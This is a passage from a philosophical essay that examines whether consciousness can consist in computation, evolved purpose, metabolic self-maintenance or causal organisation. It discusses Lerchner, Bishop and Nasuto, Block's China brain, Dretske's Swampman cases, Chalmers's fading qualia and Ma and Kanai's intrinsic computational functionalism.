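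Bishop and Nasuto, who defend Lerchner, note that Seraphina (2026) also accuses him of circularity. They answer, following Ganesh (2026), that the functionalists are the ones arguing in a circle. They say the only reason to count a non-biological system as conscious is that it carries out the right computation, which assumes that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Even if they are right, this does not help Lerchner, since both sides may be arguing in circles.

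Lerchner also argues that a simulation lacks the powers of what it simulates. For example, a computer that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. The LessWrong post objects that thinking is different, because to think is to process ideas, and that a robot's processing can close a gripper just as a brain's can move a hand. Lerchner does not deny that the robot's hardware has effects, but he argues that the meaning of its symbols has none. On his account, a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because the system feels pain.

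But a neuron also fires when a voltage crosses a threshold. If that were enough to show that pain has no effect in a computer, it would show the same about a brain. Lerchner answers that in a living creature the experience is itself a physical process, and so has physical effects. A functionalist can say this too, by identifying the experience with the physical process that carries out the computation. The example of photosynthesis will mostly persuade people who already think that experience is like glucose, which a simulation can't produce, rather than like a sum, which it can.

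### Dancing with Pixies

Functionalists can also challenge the second premise by accepting every reading. On this view, a device carries out all the computations its structure supports, and people choose only which of them to mention. *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* lists three choices someone must make to say which algorithm a physical system is running: which causal relations to mark off from their surroundings, which inputs and outputs to attend to, and what the states of those inputs and outputs mean. Someone who ignores the half adder's green light can describe the rest as an AND gate, but the AND gate was already there, along with the half adder.

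Bishop's "Dancing with Pixies" argument, first published in 2002, is meant to show that accepting every reading leads to absurdity. Suppose a robot feels pain for one minute because of the program it is running, and someone records the series of computational states it goes through. By Putnam's method, they can map the states that a rock goes through in a minute onto the same series. If going through that series is enough for pain, the rock is in pain too. Other mappings would give the rock other experiences, and the same would be true of clouds and rivers. Bishop and Nasuto argue that a theory fails to explain consciousness if it cannot distinguish conscious systems from rocks.

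For this to work, a mapping drawn up afterwards, covering only the states the rock went through, must be enough to make the rock carry out the computation. Bishop and Nasuto say that researchers in "natural computation" now widely accept that any physical system can be interpreted as carrying out a given computation over a limited time. Under David Chalmers's conditions, that interpretation does not make the rock carry out the computation, because the rock has no separate parts that would have responded differently if the robot's sensors had picked up something else.

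A defender of the reductio may object that the robot's sensors picked up nothing else during the painful minute, and that it is odd to think events that never happened could affect how something feels. A functionalist can reply that experience depends on how the system's parts are connected now. What the system would have done also depends on how it is built now. For example, a half adder with both switches at 0 and a half adder with all its wires cut both show two dark lights, but they would behave differently if someone moved a switch, because only one is connected.

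With this restriction, accepting every reading has odd consequences but not absurd ones. Oron Shagrir's three-level circuits could in principle form a device that runs a program for pain under one grouping and a different program under another. A functionalist who accepts both readings would have to say that the device is in pain whichever grouping its owner prefers, and that it may be having a second experience at the same time. This is hard to believe, but the pain would not depend on an observer.

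### Purposes that no observer assigns

Someone may find this too generous and think a device should have only one correct reading. For a calculator, the purpose given by its designers and users determines that reading, so the second premise is true of calculators. But it doesn't follow that it is true of animals.

Searle shows that being a symbol is not a feature that physics describes, and infers that it depends on an observer. Preston points out that this does not follow, because a feature can be neither described by physics nor dependent on an observer. His examples are the functions of hearts and kidneys, which may not reduce to physics but do not depend on how anyone treats these organs. Preston calls these functions intrinsic, meaning only that they follow from the nature of the organ, but they are relational if they come from natural selection.

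The imaginary plankton described by Fresco and colleagues is an example for computation. What its movements did for its ancestors can settle which movements count as the same output, so the second premise is false of this grouping. The premise may still be true of the choice to call that output 1.

Preston would resist this use of his examples. He thinks that calling what happens in a natural system "computation" extends a concept people made for their own devices, and that we should not present this as a discovery that the same kind of activity goes on in both. He may be right about the word. But if the plankton's response has two values and not three, that is true whether or not we call it "computation".

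Defenders of the argument can replace "observer-relative" with "relational" throughout. The new version excludes evolved purposes too, but it needs a stronger first premise.

| Version | What it requires of experience | What it requires of computation | Which premise is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| About observers | It does not depend on anyone's assigning it | It depends on someone's assigning it | The second, because evolved purposes can settle some groupings |
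| About relations | It depends only on how the subject is | It depends on things outside the system | The first, because a toothache might depend on the past in ways the patient cannot feel |

The toothache example supports the first premise only in the version about observers. A toothache hurts whatever the dentist thinks, but this does not show that an exact duplicate of the patient with no ancestors would also feel pain. An argument that takes its first premise from the version about observers and its second from the version about relations therefore does not establish its conclusion.

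The purposes an animal has because it maintains itself are a problem for both versions of the argument, since they do not depend on an observer and an exact duplicate of the living animal would share them. If these purposes can settle how the animal's states are grouped, the grouping is about as intrinsic to the animal as its experience is.

Bishop and Nasuto accept much of what this requires. They hold that hunger matters to a living body because of how the body maintains itself, not because an interpreter says so. They use this against computational functionalism, since a program has nothing at stake. But it also implies standards of success and failure that nobody assigns, which a functionalist could use to say which states of an animal count as the same. Whether these standards would also explain why the animal feels anything is a separate question.

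### The regress of assigners

If every computation needs a conscious assigner, functionalism faces a serious problem. Suppose Ann's laptop computes because Ann assigns meanings to its states. If Ann's own consciousness consisted in a computation, someone else would have to assign meanings to the states of her brain. That person would also be conscious, and so would need a third person to do the same for them. The series cannot go on forever, because the first conscious animal had nobody to assign meanings to its states. Two people could not assign meanings to each other's states either, since each would have to be conscious before the other could be. So at least one assigner must have a consciousness that does not consist in computation.

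This reasoning is valid, but it adds no support for the second premise. It shows that it cannot be true both that every computation needs a conscious assigner and that consciousness consists in computing. Lerchner and Searle reject the second claim, and a functionalist will reject the first.

Searle finds the same regress in cognitive science. David Marr describes vision as a process that turns an image on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the world, and Searle asks who is reading the description. He calls this imaginary reader a homunculus, a little person in the head. Daniel Dennett's standard reply is that scientists can replace a clever homunculus with several stupider ones until there is nothing clever left to explain. For example, a machine can multiply six by eight by adding six to itself seven times. To add, it can convert the numbers to binary and follow a simple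 procedure whose most basic steps are only printing a zero or erasing a one.

Searle answers that something still has to make the lowest-level states count as zeros and ones. Dennett's method of breaking a task into smaller tasks explains how stupid parts can produce a clever result, but Searle is right that it doesn't explain what makes a state a zero or a one. A conscious reader is only one possible answer, though. If a small part of an animal has the evolved purpose of responding to one group of states and not another, the series of homunculi can end with that part.

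It is also unclear how a conscious assigner would settle what a system computes. Saul Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that a person means addition and not quaddition. Anyone who answers by appealing to the person's consciousness has to explain how an experience could fix the result for sums the person has never considered. Searle's exception for conscious arithmetic assumes that the person is following the rule for addition, so even if consciousness does stop the regress, he has not explained how.

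### Systems that interpret themselves

A system might not need an outside interpreter if it interprets its own states. *The Mode of Computing* (2019) takes this view of brains. In artificial computing, the machine computes and a person interprets it, but in natural computing the same individual does both. Computing, interpreting and consciousness would then be three aspects of one phenomenon. This view removes the separate interpreter but doesn't explain what interpreting consists of.

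*Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) gives a general argument that the problem comes back if the interpreting is itself a computation. Computation takes abstract inputs, such as numbers, and gives abstract outputs. Before anyone can compute with the states of a physical thing, something has to map those states to abstract ones. If this mapping were only a computation, its inputs would already be abstract, and an earlier mapping would have had to supply them. So the first mapping, from a physical system to a representation, cannot be purely computational. The interpreter may be the system itself, but it has to be physical, because a simulation of the interpreter would have only abstract inputs.

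The argument is convincing if "computation" means a piece of mathematics, because a mathematical function cannot take in a voltage. But computational functionalists say that minds depend on physical systems carrying out computations, and those systems have physical inputs. Pressing a calculator's keys moves physical parts, and no mapping has to turn the key press into a number first. The calculator's designers did have to decide which key stands for 7, so this reply works only for systems that can do without such decisions.

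In a guest post on the blog Conscious Entities, a programmer named Sergio suggests how a brain might do without outside observers. He accepts that computations are open to interpretation and that meaning therefore needs a fixed point to start from. He proposes the organism as that fixed point. It takes in signals from its surroundings and usually responds in ways that keep it intact, so all its signals bear on its survival.

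The commentator Jochen took this to mean that the correct map of a brain is the one on which the brain represents itself and its situation accurately, and objected that somebody has to judge whether the representation matches the situation. Judging that requires a second map, from the situation to the content of the representation, and people can choose this map as freely as the first. Creatures very different from us might see a match where we see none.

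Jochen's objection works against accounts based on accurate self-representation, because a representation is accurate only under some interpretation. It is less effective against accounts based on survival. When a bacterium swims towards sugar and lives, nobody has to check whether a representation of it is accurate. Its response kept it alive and another would not have, which makes some ways of grouping its states better than others. If "interpreting" a state means only using it in this way, then interpreting is a causal process and needs no further interpreter. This process does not settle whether a state is a 0 or a 1, but neither the bacterium's survival nor the causal definition of pain depends on those labels. Kanai similarly replies to Lerchner by basing consciousness on causal organisation instead of labels.

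Lerchner comes close to granting this. He says that his mapmaker is the whole organism, not a little person reading symbols inside the brain. In his account, the organism's metabolism filters a continuous environment into separate states without any deliberate choice, and the organism is an experiencing subject. But a bacterium also has a metabolism, which makes it respond to some chemicals and ignore others. Either the bacterium has experiences, or a living thing can sort its environment into separate states without having any.

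## Experience grounded in natural purposes

Purposes that arise from evolution or self-maintenance do not need anyone to assign them, so an account of experience could use them without relying on an outside observer. Functionalists, however, first turned to purpose to exclude systems that seem to have the right causal roles but no experiences.

### A billion people copying a brain

Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) gives the best-known example, an artificial body that looks like yours but has a radio link in place of a brain. Officials in China agree to run it for an hour and give each of a billion people a two-way radio and a simple task. Satellites display a letter, visible to everyone, that represents the whole system's current state. One person's only task might be to wait until the letter is G and signal 17 arrives from the body's senses, then send command 191 to its muscles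 and change the letter to M. Together, the tasks fully specify how your mental states lead to one another and to your movements.

For that hour, the system has all the causal roles that make up your mind on a simple version of functionalism. Putnam's rock matched a program on only one run, but these people would also have responded correctly to signals they never received. So if the table implies that you are in pain, it implies that the system is too. Block thinks there is serious doubt that the system itself, as opposed to the people in it, has any experience.

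Putnam had tried to exclude such cases, with swarms of bees in mind, by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can be made of parts with the same kind of organisation. In response, Block imagines a region of space where tiny people fly ships the size of electrons and protons in ways that imitate our chemical elements. You settle there and eat the local food, and after a few years your body consists mostly of their ships. Your nerves work as they always did, and Block thinks you would still feel pain.

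An appeal to purpose can separate the two cases. William Lycan (1987) and Elliott Sober (1985) held that a mental state requires parts with the right purposes, and that the members of Block's population lack them. Lancaster University's *Calculation & Consciousness* explains that, on this kind of view, an experience is a biological function, so a system could perform the brain's calculations without feeling anything. The people with radios have no history of being selected to do the work of neurons, but the settler's neurons keep their original purpose, whatever their atoms are made of.

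But Block's system does have a purpose, because the officials organised it to reproduce a mind. The functionalist has to explain why only purposes nobody assigned count. Evolved purposes could also occur in systems that don't seem conscious. Suppose tiny creatures had done the work of neurons in human skulls for millions of years, passing from mother to child. Each creature would then have the evolved purpose of a neuron. Anyone who doubts that Block's system feels pain will probably also doubt that a head full of these creatures does, despite its long history.

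Block himself uses the system's origin only as evidence. People built the system to imitate human screams and winces, so we can explain its screams without supposing that it is in pain. Nobody designed humans to imitate anything, so that explanation isn't available for human screams. This makes purpose relevant to what we should believe about a system, but it doesn't make experience consist in having a purpose.

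### Dretske's theory of experience

Fred Dretske's theory makes experience consist in having a purpose. He starts with instruments such as speedometers. A speedometer represents a car's speed because its function is to indicate speed, so a speedometer jammed at 100 in a parked car is wrong. *Experience as Representation* calls such representations conventional, since people could change what an instrument represents by using it differently. Dretske thinks the senses represent things naturally, without anyone giving their states a meaning.

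He developed the theory in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995). Its main steps, as Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, presents them, are these:

1. A state represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating that property.
2. Natural selection gave the senses functions of this kind. Some states of the visual system, for example, are for indicating that something is blue.
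3. The quality of an experience is the property that the sensory state represents things as having. What it is like to see blue is fixed by the fact that the state is for indicating blue.

A brain state can fail to fulfil its purpose, which helps Dretske explain hallucination. When someone hallucinates a pink rat, their brain state represents something pink and rat-shaped, although nothing in their brain is either. Dretske compares the state to a radar blip that represents an approaching aircraft when there is none. The theory can treat pain in an amputated foot in the same way. The brain state's purpose is to indicate damage to the foot, and the person can feel pain there even though the foot is gone.

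The theory also separates experience from thought. A child who sees a tree for the first time has the same experience as an adult looking from the same angle, but only the adult believes it is a tree. Skokowski compares an inherited sense to a speedometer with no numbers on its dial. The sense already varies with the world, as the needle does with the car's speed, and learning is like painting on the numbers.

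Bodies contain many indicators that nobody feels. In David Marr's theory, the visual system finds edges by detecting where a second derivative passes through zero, but people see only the edges. Sensors in the arteries are for indicating blood pressure, but we usually don't feel what they register. Dretske therefore counts an inherited representation as an experience only if learning could turn it into a belief. This restriction gives sensible answers, but it doesn't depend on what a state is for. Two states could both be for indicating something, and only one would be an experience, because of how they connect to belief, which is a matter of causal role.

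### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. The lightning destroys him and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson argued that Swampman nevertheless cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and that his words mean nothing.

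Millikan, in *On Swampkinds* (1996), quotes this passage beside one from 1984 in which she argued that such a double would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, because it would have the wrong evolutionary history. These arguments were about thought, where the conclusion is easier to accept than for experience. Block points out that a newly made copy of someone who had a bar mitzvah would not remember having one, since the copy never did.

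Combined with Dretske's theory, the case leads to a conclusion about experience. Suppose Davidson had a toothache when the lightning struck.

1. A toothache hurts because it is a state that is for indicating damage to a tooth.
2. A state is for indicating something only if past selection gave it, or the system that produces it, that purpose.
3. Swampman has no ancestors and no past, so nothing in him is a product of selection.
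4. So none of his states is for indicating anything.
5. So nothing hurts, although he holds his jaw and asks for a dentist.

Dretske accepts this, granting that organisms with identical biology but different histories could have very different experiences. He also acknowledges that philosophers who accept such a result for beliefs are often unwilling to accept it for experience. He imagines a whirlwind that happens to assemble an exact copy of his Toyota. The needle on the copy's fuel gauge falls as the tank empties, but the gauge doesn't represent the fuel level, because nothing gave it that function. This is plausible for a gauge, which gets its function from people, but it is disputed whether an ache in the jaw also needs a history.

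Dretske also argues in his book against what he calls the Internalist Intuition, the view that even if beliefs depend on things outside the head, experiences do not. To notice that I am having an experience of red, I need the concept of red, and which concepts I have depends on my history. Dretske infers that the qualities of experience are no more in the head than meanings are. But he also holds that someone can be aware of red without having the concept. The argument therefore shows at most that Swampman cannot think that his tooth hurts, not that it doesn't hurt.

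Michael Tye, who also explains experience by what it represents, revised the theory instead. On his version, a sensory state represents whatever it would track under optimal conditions. For evolved animals, those are the conditions their senses evolved to work in. For Swampman, they can be conditions in which he does well, so if his eyes guide him successfully to food and shelter, he sees colours as Davidson did. Tye reaches the answer most people want, but only by dropping evolved purpose in Swampman's case, where it implied the opposite.

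### Imagined duplicates and actual kinds

Millikan denies that an imagined duplicate can refute a theory of this kind. She argues that science studies "real kinds", groups whose members resemble one another for a reason, so that people can learn about most of the group from a few examples. Humans are alike because they copied their genes from common ancestors and lived under similar pressures. Swampman, the chance duplicate of Davidson, resembles him because the two have the same inner structure, and resembles other humans only because Davidson does. Swamp creatures as a group have nothing in common, since chance could assemble anything from a person to the Eiffel Tower. Millikan adds that thinking is no more the function of Swampman's brain than any other use the brain might have.

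David Papineau makes a related argument in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001). He defends the view that beliefs are states with a certain selection history, and treats it as a scientific discovery like the discovery that water is H₂O. We can imagine a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else, but this does not count against the chemists' claim, which is about the liquid that actually fills rivers. Likewise, merely imagined Swamppeople do not threaten a claim about what actual believers have in common, although many real ones would.

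Papineau came to this position after a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. Papineau first answered that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs. The student replied that cows are conscious too, and most people eat them. Papineau now says that we care about the causal role of beliefs, which Swamppeople's states would also play, and not about the history behind it. Dretske has to accept more than Swamppeople's lack of beliefs, because if experience is a kind of representation, as he holds, then a creature that represents nothing also feels nothing.

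Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that water's molecular structure explains why it boils and flows as it does, but a state's selection history does not explain its present effects in this way. Those effects depend on the state's present structure, which Swampman shares. A description such as "the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth" can also pick out water without stating what water is. Papineau replies in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022) that the nature of a kind has to explain why certain features keep occurring together across its members, not how each member comes to have them. Flying insect-eaters such as swallows, bats and dragonflies share sharp senses, agility and wide mouths because similar selection pressures shaped them all. Eyes have also evolved separately dozens of times, and Papineau argues that common selection pressures explain why systems that represent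 the world are so alike.

This is a good answer for representation, but it is harder to apply to experience. Saul Kripke pointed out that something can look and taste like water without being water, but that anything that feels like pain is pain. So if Swampman's jaw feels to him as Davidson's did, Dretske can't call this fake pain in the way that chemists can call the imagined liquid fake water. He has to make the stronger claim that Swampman feels nothing at all. Showing that actual sufferers share a selection history doesn't establish this, because that history might only have caused them to have the kind of brain that feels pain.

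### When only the surroundings change

The case of the migrated plankton raises a similar problem without involving a duplicate. On Fresco and colleagues' account, the plankton's light system stopped computing once nothing in the new waters depended on its output. If an experience consisted in such a computation, the experience would stop too, even though nothing inside the animal had changed.

A human case makes this harder to accept. Suppose a state is painful only while it helps protect the body. A patient with a broken leg enters a hospital where staff and monitors take over all the protection, so the state no longer affects the patient's survival. On this supposition, the leg should stop hurting as soon as they take over, before anyone gives the patient a painkiller.

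Dretske's theory does not imply this, because moving a patient does not change what human senses evolved to indicate. But if a purpose can lapse when selection stops maintaining it, an animal could match a remote ancestor's nervous system cell for cell but lack the ancestor's experiences. The experiences would not have stopped in any particular generation.

These results conflict with the intuition that experience depends only on what happens inside the subject. Horgan and Tienson hold that experience is "narrow", meaning that it depends on nothing outside the head except as a cause. On their view, a flash of light can cause an experience by changing the brain, but the experience would have been the same if the brain had reached that state without the flash. Lalor (1999), in *Intentionality and Qualia*, argues instead that the quality of experience depends partly on the subject's surroundings.

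Medicine provides one ground for the intuition. Anaesthetics remove pain by acting on the nervous system, stimulating the brain can produce flashes of light, and people can have vivid experiences in dreams with little input from their surroundings. These findings are good evidence that an experience doesn't require a matching object to be present. But every patient studied had an evolutionary history, so the findings provide no evidence about what would happen without one.

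Introspection is a weaker reason to doubt that experience depends on evolutionary history. People cannot feel that history, so we should expect a toothache to seem unrelated to their ancestors even if it depends on them.

The best reason is that experiences seem to affect what people do. Davidson holds his jaw because it hurts. Swampman's nerves make him hold his jaw in the same way. If Swampman feels no pain, the pain seems to have added nothing in Davidson's case either. Papineau accepts that classifying a state by its selection history gives it no causal power. A defender of Dretske can say that Davidson's pain still causes the movement, just as a genuine banknote can operate a vending machine that would also accept a perfect forgery. But the note's genuineness plays no part in operating the machine, and it is hard to believe that how pain feels plays no part in making people hold their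 jaws.

So the intuition has some support, though less than its strength suggests. An account consistent with the intuition has an advantage over Dretske's if it can explain experience at least as well.

### Living bodies and what is at stake for them

Self-maintaining purpose seems to offer this advantage, because an exact duplicate of a living animal would have it too. In Swampman's first instant, his organs would not yet have done anything to maintain him, but within seconds they would have the same purposes as Davidson's, even though Swampman has no ancestors.

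Bishop and Nasuto call their version metabolic physicalism, the view that experience depends on the physical processes by which a living thing produces and maintains itself. They draw on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called such self-production "autopoiesis". A cell continually rebuilds the molecules that rebuild it, whereas a robot's parts are made in a factory. Bishop and Nasuto call such a robot a "tin-can robot" because it can look for a charging point but has no stake in whether it finds one.

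The philosopher Mark Bickhard uses self-maintenance to explain how a living thing can be wrong. In Bishop and Nasuto's summary, a representation is correct if acting on it helps maintain the organism and incorrect otherwise. By this standard, a bird that treats a poisonous berry as food makes a mistake, regardless of what its ancestors ate or what any observer thinks.

Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) connects such standards to mind more generally, arguing that the organisation of living things is a simple version of the organisation of minds. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that the brain constantly predicts the body's condition to keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar within safe limits. He proposes that emotions and moods are these predictions as the subject experiences them, and he therefore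 thinks that being alive may be necessary for being conscious.

Grounding purpose in self-maintenance works better for duplicates than for changes of surroundings. A heart contributes to survival mostly through what happens inside the body, but an eye's contribution depends on things outside the body. An eye doesn't help an animal find food in a dark cave. If an eye's purpose depends on what it currently contributes, the eye can lose that purpose when the animal moves into the cave.

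| What experience depends on | Does Swampman have experiences? | Could a move change experience while the body stays the same? |
|---|---|---|
| What the senses evolved to indicate (Dretske) | No | Not for the individual that moves |
| What the senses track when the creature does well (Tye, for Swampman) | Yes, if he does well | Yes |
| What each sense now contributes to survival | Yes, once it contributes | Yes |
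| The metabolism of the whole organism (Bishop and Nasuto) | Yes | No |

Bishop and Nasuto avoid the problem by basing experience on the metabolism of the whole organism. But an animal's metabolism can be much the same whether it is looking at something blue or something green, so it is not obvious what in their account would make those experiences different. Dretske can at least say that they differ because one state is for indicating blue and the other is for indicating green.

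### The robot run by rat neurons

Bishop and Nasuto also appeal to an experiment in which Nasuto, Kevin Warwick and colleagues (2010) grew neurons from a rat's cortex on a plate of electrodes and connected them to a small wheeled robot. The robot's sensors sent signals to the neurons, and the neurons' activity controlled the motors. Bishop and Nasuto report that the system gave no evidence of agency or understanding, or that anything mattered to it. They conclude that living tissue is not enough without the metabolic organisation of a whole animal.

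The robot shows that a culture of living neurons can replace a controller without producing an animal's behaviour. It can't show that the culture had no experiences, because nobody had a test for them. Behaviour would be a poor test by Bishop and Nasuto's own standard, since they hold that a machine could behave exactly like a mouse and have no experiences.

The result also cannot show that metabolism was the missing ingredient. The culture lacked a body and its hormones, but it also lacked the structure of a rat's brain and the development that produces it. A functionalist would expect the same result, because a layer of neurons on a plate does not have the causal organisation of a brain. An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to preserve a brain's organisation outside a living body, or disrupt that organisation while keeping the brain in the body.

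The neurons were also alive. Each took in nutrients and repaired itself, while the plate and the wheels did not. If self-maintenance is enough for experience, then experience was still present in the individual cells during the experiment.

### Single cells

*Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism that contracts when knocked. Bishop and Nasuto describe work by Rajan and colleagues (2026) showing that repeated knocks make it less likely to contract. Calcium signals inside the cell lead to chemical changes in its surface receptors, much as similar signals change the connections between neurons when an animal learns. When the cell divides, its daughter cells can inherit this reduced response.

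Bishop and Nasuto take this as support for their view, since the cell learns through its own chemistry and not by running a program. But the cell also meets their conditions for having something at stake. They write that consciousness is an intrinsic property of living systems, which seems to commit them to saying that bacteria and grass are conscious. A human body would also contain trillions of conscious cells, each a subject distinct from the person. This is less extravagant than saying that rocks are conscious, but Bishop and Nasuto reject computational functionalism because it attributes consciousness to too many things, so they need to explain why their own theory does not.

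They could not easily reply that cells maintain themselves to a lesser degree than animals. They rely on Robert Rosen's account of life, in which a living system produces everything that its own production requires. They also rely on Aloisius Louie's proof that a system has this closed organisation either fully or not at all. They use the proof to argue that nobody could reach life by gradually adding parts to a machine, but it also means that if a bacterium has the organisation, it has it as fully as a person does.

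The other response is to add a condition. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson doubted that a single cell has experiences and thought that experience probably requires a nervous system. Seth's proposal about predictions of the body's state also excludes most cells. These restrictions are reasonable, but animals and bacteria both maintain themselves, so the nervous system or the predictions, rather than self-maintenance, would explain why an animal is conscious and a bacterium is not.

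### Survival and computation

Survival alone would not determine whether the imaginary plankton computes AND or OR, because feeding and getting away from competitors both help it survive but require its movements to be grouped differently. This is a problem for a computational functionalist, who might hope to use self-maintenance instead to settle which computation an animal carries out.

The functionalist can accept, as Fresco and colleagues do, that one animal carries out both computations at once. But if each computation were enough for an experience, the plankton would have two experiences of the same light, or something other than survival would have to determine which one it had. Bishop and Nasuto avoid this problem because they don't think experience consists in computing.

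They also reply to the worry that metabolism might be only the brain's power supply. The pumps that keep a neuron ready to fire run on a molecule called ATP. Some ATP also leaves the cell and breaks down into adenosine, which dampens later firing, so what a neuron does depends partly on its recent metabolism. This is a good reason to include metabolism in a description of how the brain works. A functionalist can include it too, by adding adenosine's effects to the causal roles.

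### Having a stake and feeling it

When Bishop and Nasuto say that hunger "matters" to a living body, the word can mean that hunger affects whether the body survives, or that the subject cares about it. Rain matters to an oak in the first sense, but few people think the oak cares about rain.

General anaesthesia separates the two senses in a human being. During an operation, the patient's cells keep producing energy and repairing themselves, and the immune system fights bacteria. The patient has a great deal at stake but normally feels nothing. If the metabolism of the whole organism were enough for experience, the patient would feel something.

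A defender can answer that the drug disrupts the particular living processes that constitute experience. That may well be true, but then self-maintenance is at most a background condition for those processes, and we still need to know what distinguishes them from other living processes.

Bishop and Nasuto anticipate the objection that their starting point is magical. They reply that self-maintenance is an ordinary physical property and that, as Bickhard argues, standards of correctness follow from it. They then list the "phenomenal, intentional, and normative properties" of consciousness together as properties of living organisation. Bickhard's argument supports including the normative properties, since a bird can be wrong about a berry by the standard of its own survival. But it gives no reason to think that being wrong or in danger feels like anything.

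Their test for consciousness does not fill this gap. They propose asking whether a system physically is the process that constitutes experience or only models it, just as a storm is wet and a simulated storm is not. People know which process to look for in a storm, but to apply the test to a bacterium or a culture of neurons, they would already have to know which living process is the experience. Being alive is not enough, because the anaesthetised patient is alive but has no experience.

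## Experience grounded in causal structure

General anaesthesia leaves a patient's metabolism running but changes how the parts of the brain affect one another. A functionalist can take this to suggest that experience depends on a system's causal organisation rather than on what its parts are for. Causal organisation means which parts the system has, which states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the others. It stays the same whichever state people call 1, and whether natural selection, an engineer or a bolt of lightning put the parts together.

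### Replacing neurons one at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) is the best-known defence of this view. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance holds that if a system has experiences, any system with the same fine-grained organisation has experiences of exactly the same kind. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do, and in a brain the level of neurons is probably detailed enough. The two systems must also be in corresponding states. Otherwise, a sleeping person would count as having the same organisation as a duplicate who is awake.

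Chalmers grants that people can coherently imagine a silicon duplicate that feels nothing. He argues that the laws of nature probably don't allow one.

1. Suppose a robot has your organisation, with silicon chips in place of your neurons, and has no experiences.
2. Between you and the robot lies a series of systems, each with a few more neurons replaced. Every chip responds to signals exactly as the old neuron did, so organisation and behaviour stay the same throughout.
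3. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes at a single step or fades gradually.
4. If it vanishes at a single step, then swapping one neuron for a chip and back would switch a whole field of experience off and on. No known fundamental law has jumps like this.
5. If it fades, consider Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. He says that the uniforms are bright red and yellow and that his head is throbbing, but he experiences only pale pink and the mildest twinge. His reasoning works as well as yours, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels.
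6. Neither outcome is plausible, so the robot probably has experiences after all.

John Searle imagines a different outcome, in which the patient realises that they are going blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be the belief "I can't see anything", because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips do what the lost neurons would have done. He also considers people who are blind but insist that they can see, and says that their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's.

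A second argument concerns what an experience is like. Suppose your silicon duplicate would see blue where you see red. If surgeons replaced your brain with silicon a tenth at a time, the colour you saw would have to differ noticeably between two neighbouring stages. Suppose they install the silicon version of the tenth replaced between those stages in your head as a backup, with a switch to change between it and the original. Each flip would make the apple on your desk look blue instead of red, or red instead of blue. But your organisation would be the same either way, so you would notice nothing, even while looking straight at the apple. Chalmers finds this harder to believe than the case of Joe.

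These arguments also challenge theories that base experience on evolved purpose. A newly made chip has no evolutionary history, so on Fred Dretske's theory your experiences should fade as chips replace your neurons, unless each chip somehow takes over its neuron's purpose. Chalmers admits that the switch cannot test whether experience depends on the past, because flipping it doesn't change anyone's past. He thinks this is unlikely, since events in the distant past would have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the present body.

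By the same reasoning, Chalmers accepts that if Ned Block's billion people with radios replaced your neurons one at a time, the resulting population would have your experiences. He accepts the same conclusion even if one person does all the jobs in turn and keeps written records. To anyone who finds this absurd, he answers that it is just as strange for a mass of neurons to have experiences, yet it does.

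His conclusion is weaker than functionalism in one respect. It implies that the right organisation always comes with experience, but leaves open whether experience is anything more than organisation. It also doesn't imply that chips could have the right organisation. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if the only possible conscious systems were made of neurons and similar cells.

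### Labels, partitions and grain

The principle assumes that there is a fact about which organisation a system has. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) try to explain how this fact could exist without an observer creating it. They concede that symbols depend on observers, as Alexander Lerchner argued using the example of voltages that could represent either a melody or share prices. They set two conditions that a computational property must meet to be a candidate for explaining consciousness.

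The first condition is that the property must stay the same under any relabelling that doesn't change the system's behaviour. A triangle keeps its angles if someone swaps the x-axis and the y-axis, but whether a coin has landed heads up depends on which side people have agreed to call "heads". Ma and Kanai call a property that meets this condition "system-intrinsic". The term is broader than "intrinsic" in the sense of what an exact duplicate must share, because they don't rule out a role for relations to the environment.

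The second condition is that the system's parts constrain one another, so that changing one alters what the others do later, and that interventions on them have characteristic effects. To intervene is to set one part of the system to some value and then let the system run.

Ma and Kanai illustrate this with a small network whose nodes influence one another until they settle into one of several stored patterns. The other nodes correct a slight disturbance to one node, but a larger disturbance can switch the network to a different pattern. A lookup table, which lists an output for every input, could give all the same answers. But it has no nodes that influence one another, and disturbing its inner workings doesn't produce the same corrections or switches. It therefore fails both parts of the second condition.

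A bimetallic strip, the kind found in old thermostats, fails only one of the tests. Its two metals expand at different rates, so it bends when it warms up. The bending doesn't depend on what anyone calls it, and changing the temperature reliably changes the bend. But a single quantity describes the strip's state, so that state has no separate parts to constrain one another. The network passes every test, but Ma and Kanai still don't consider it a plausible candidate for consciousness. They expect a theory of consciousness to add requirements, such as that the system model itself.

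They then separate three choices that go into describing a system.

| Tier | What someone chooses | What constrains the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Which symbol to assign to a state | Nothing about the system |
| Partition | Where the system ends, which variables describe it and which interventions to consider | Whether the predicted effects occur |
| Grain | How finely to divide the states | The system's own transitions, given a partition and a criterion |

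In their view, Lerchner's argument succeeds against any theory that bases consciousness on labels. To extend his argument to the other two tiers, he would need to show that dividing up a system is just another way of labelling it.

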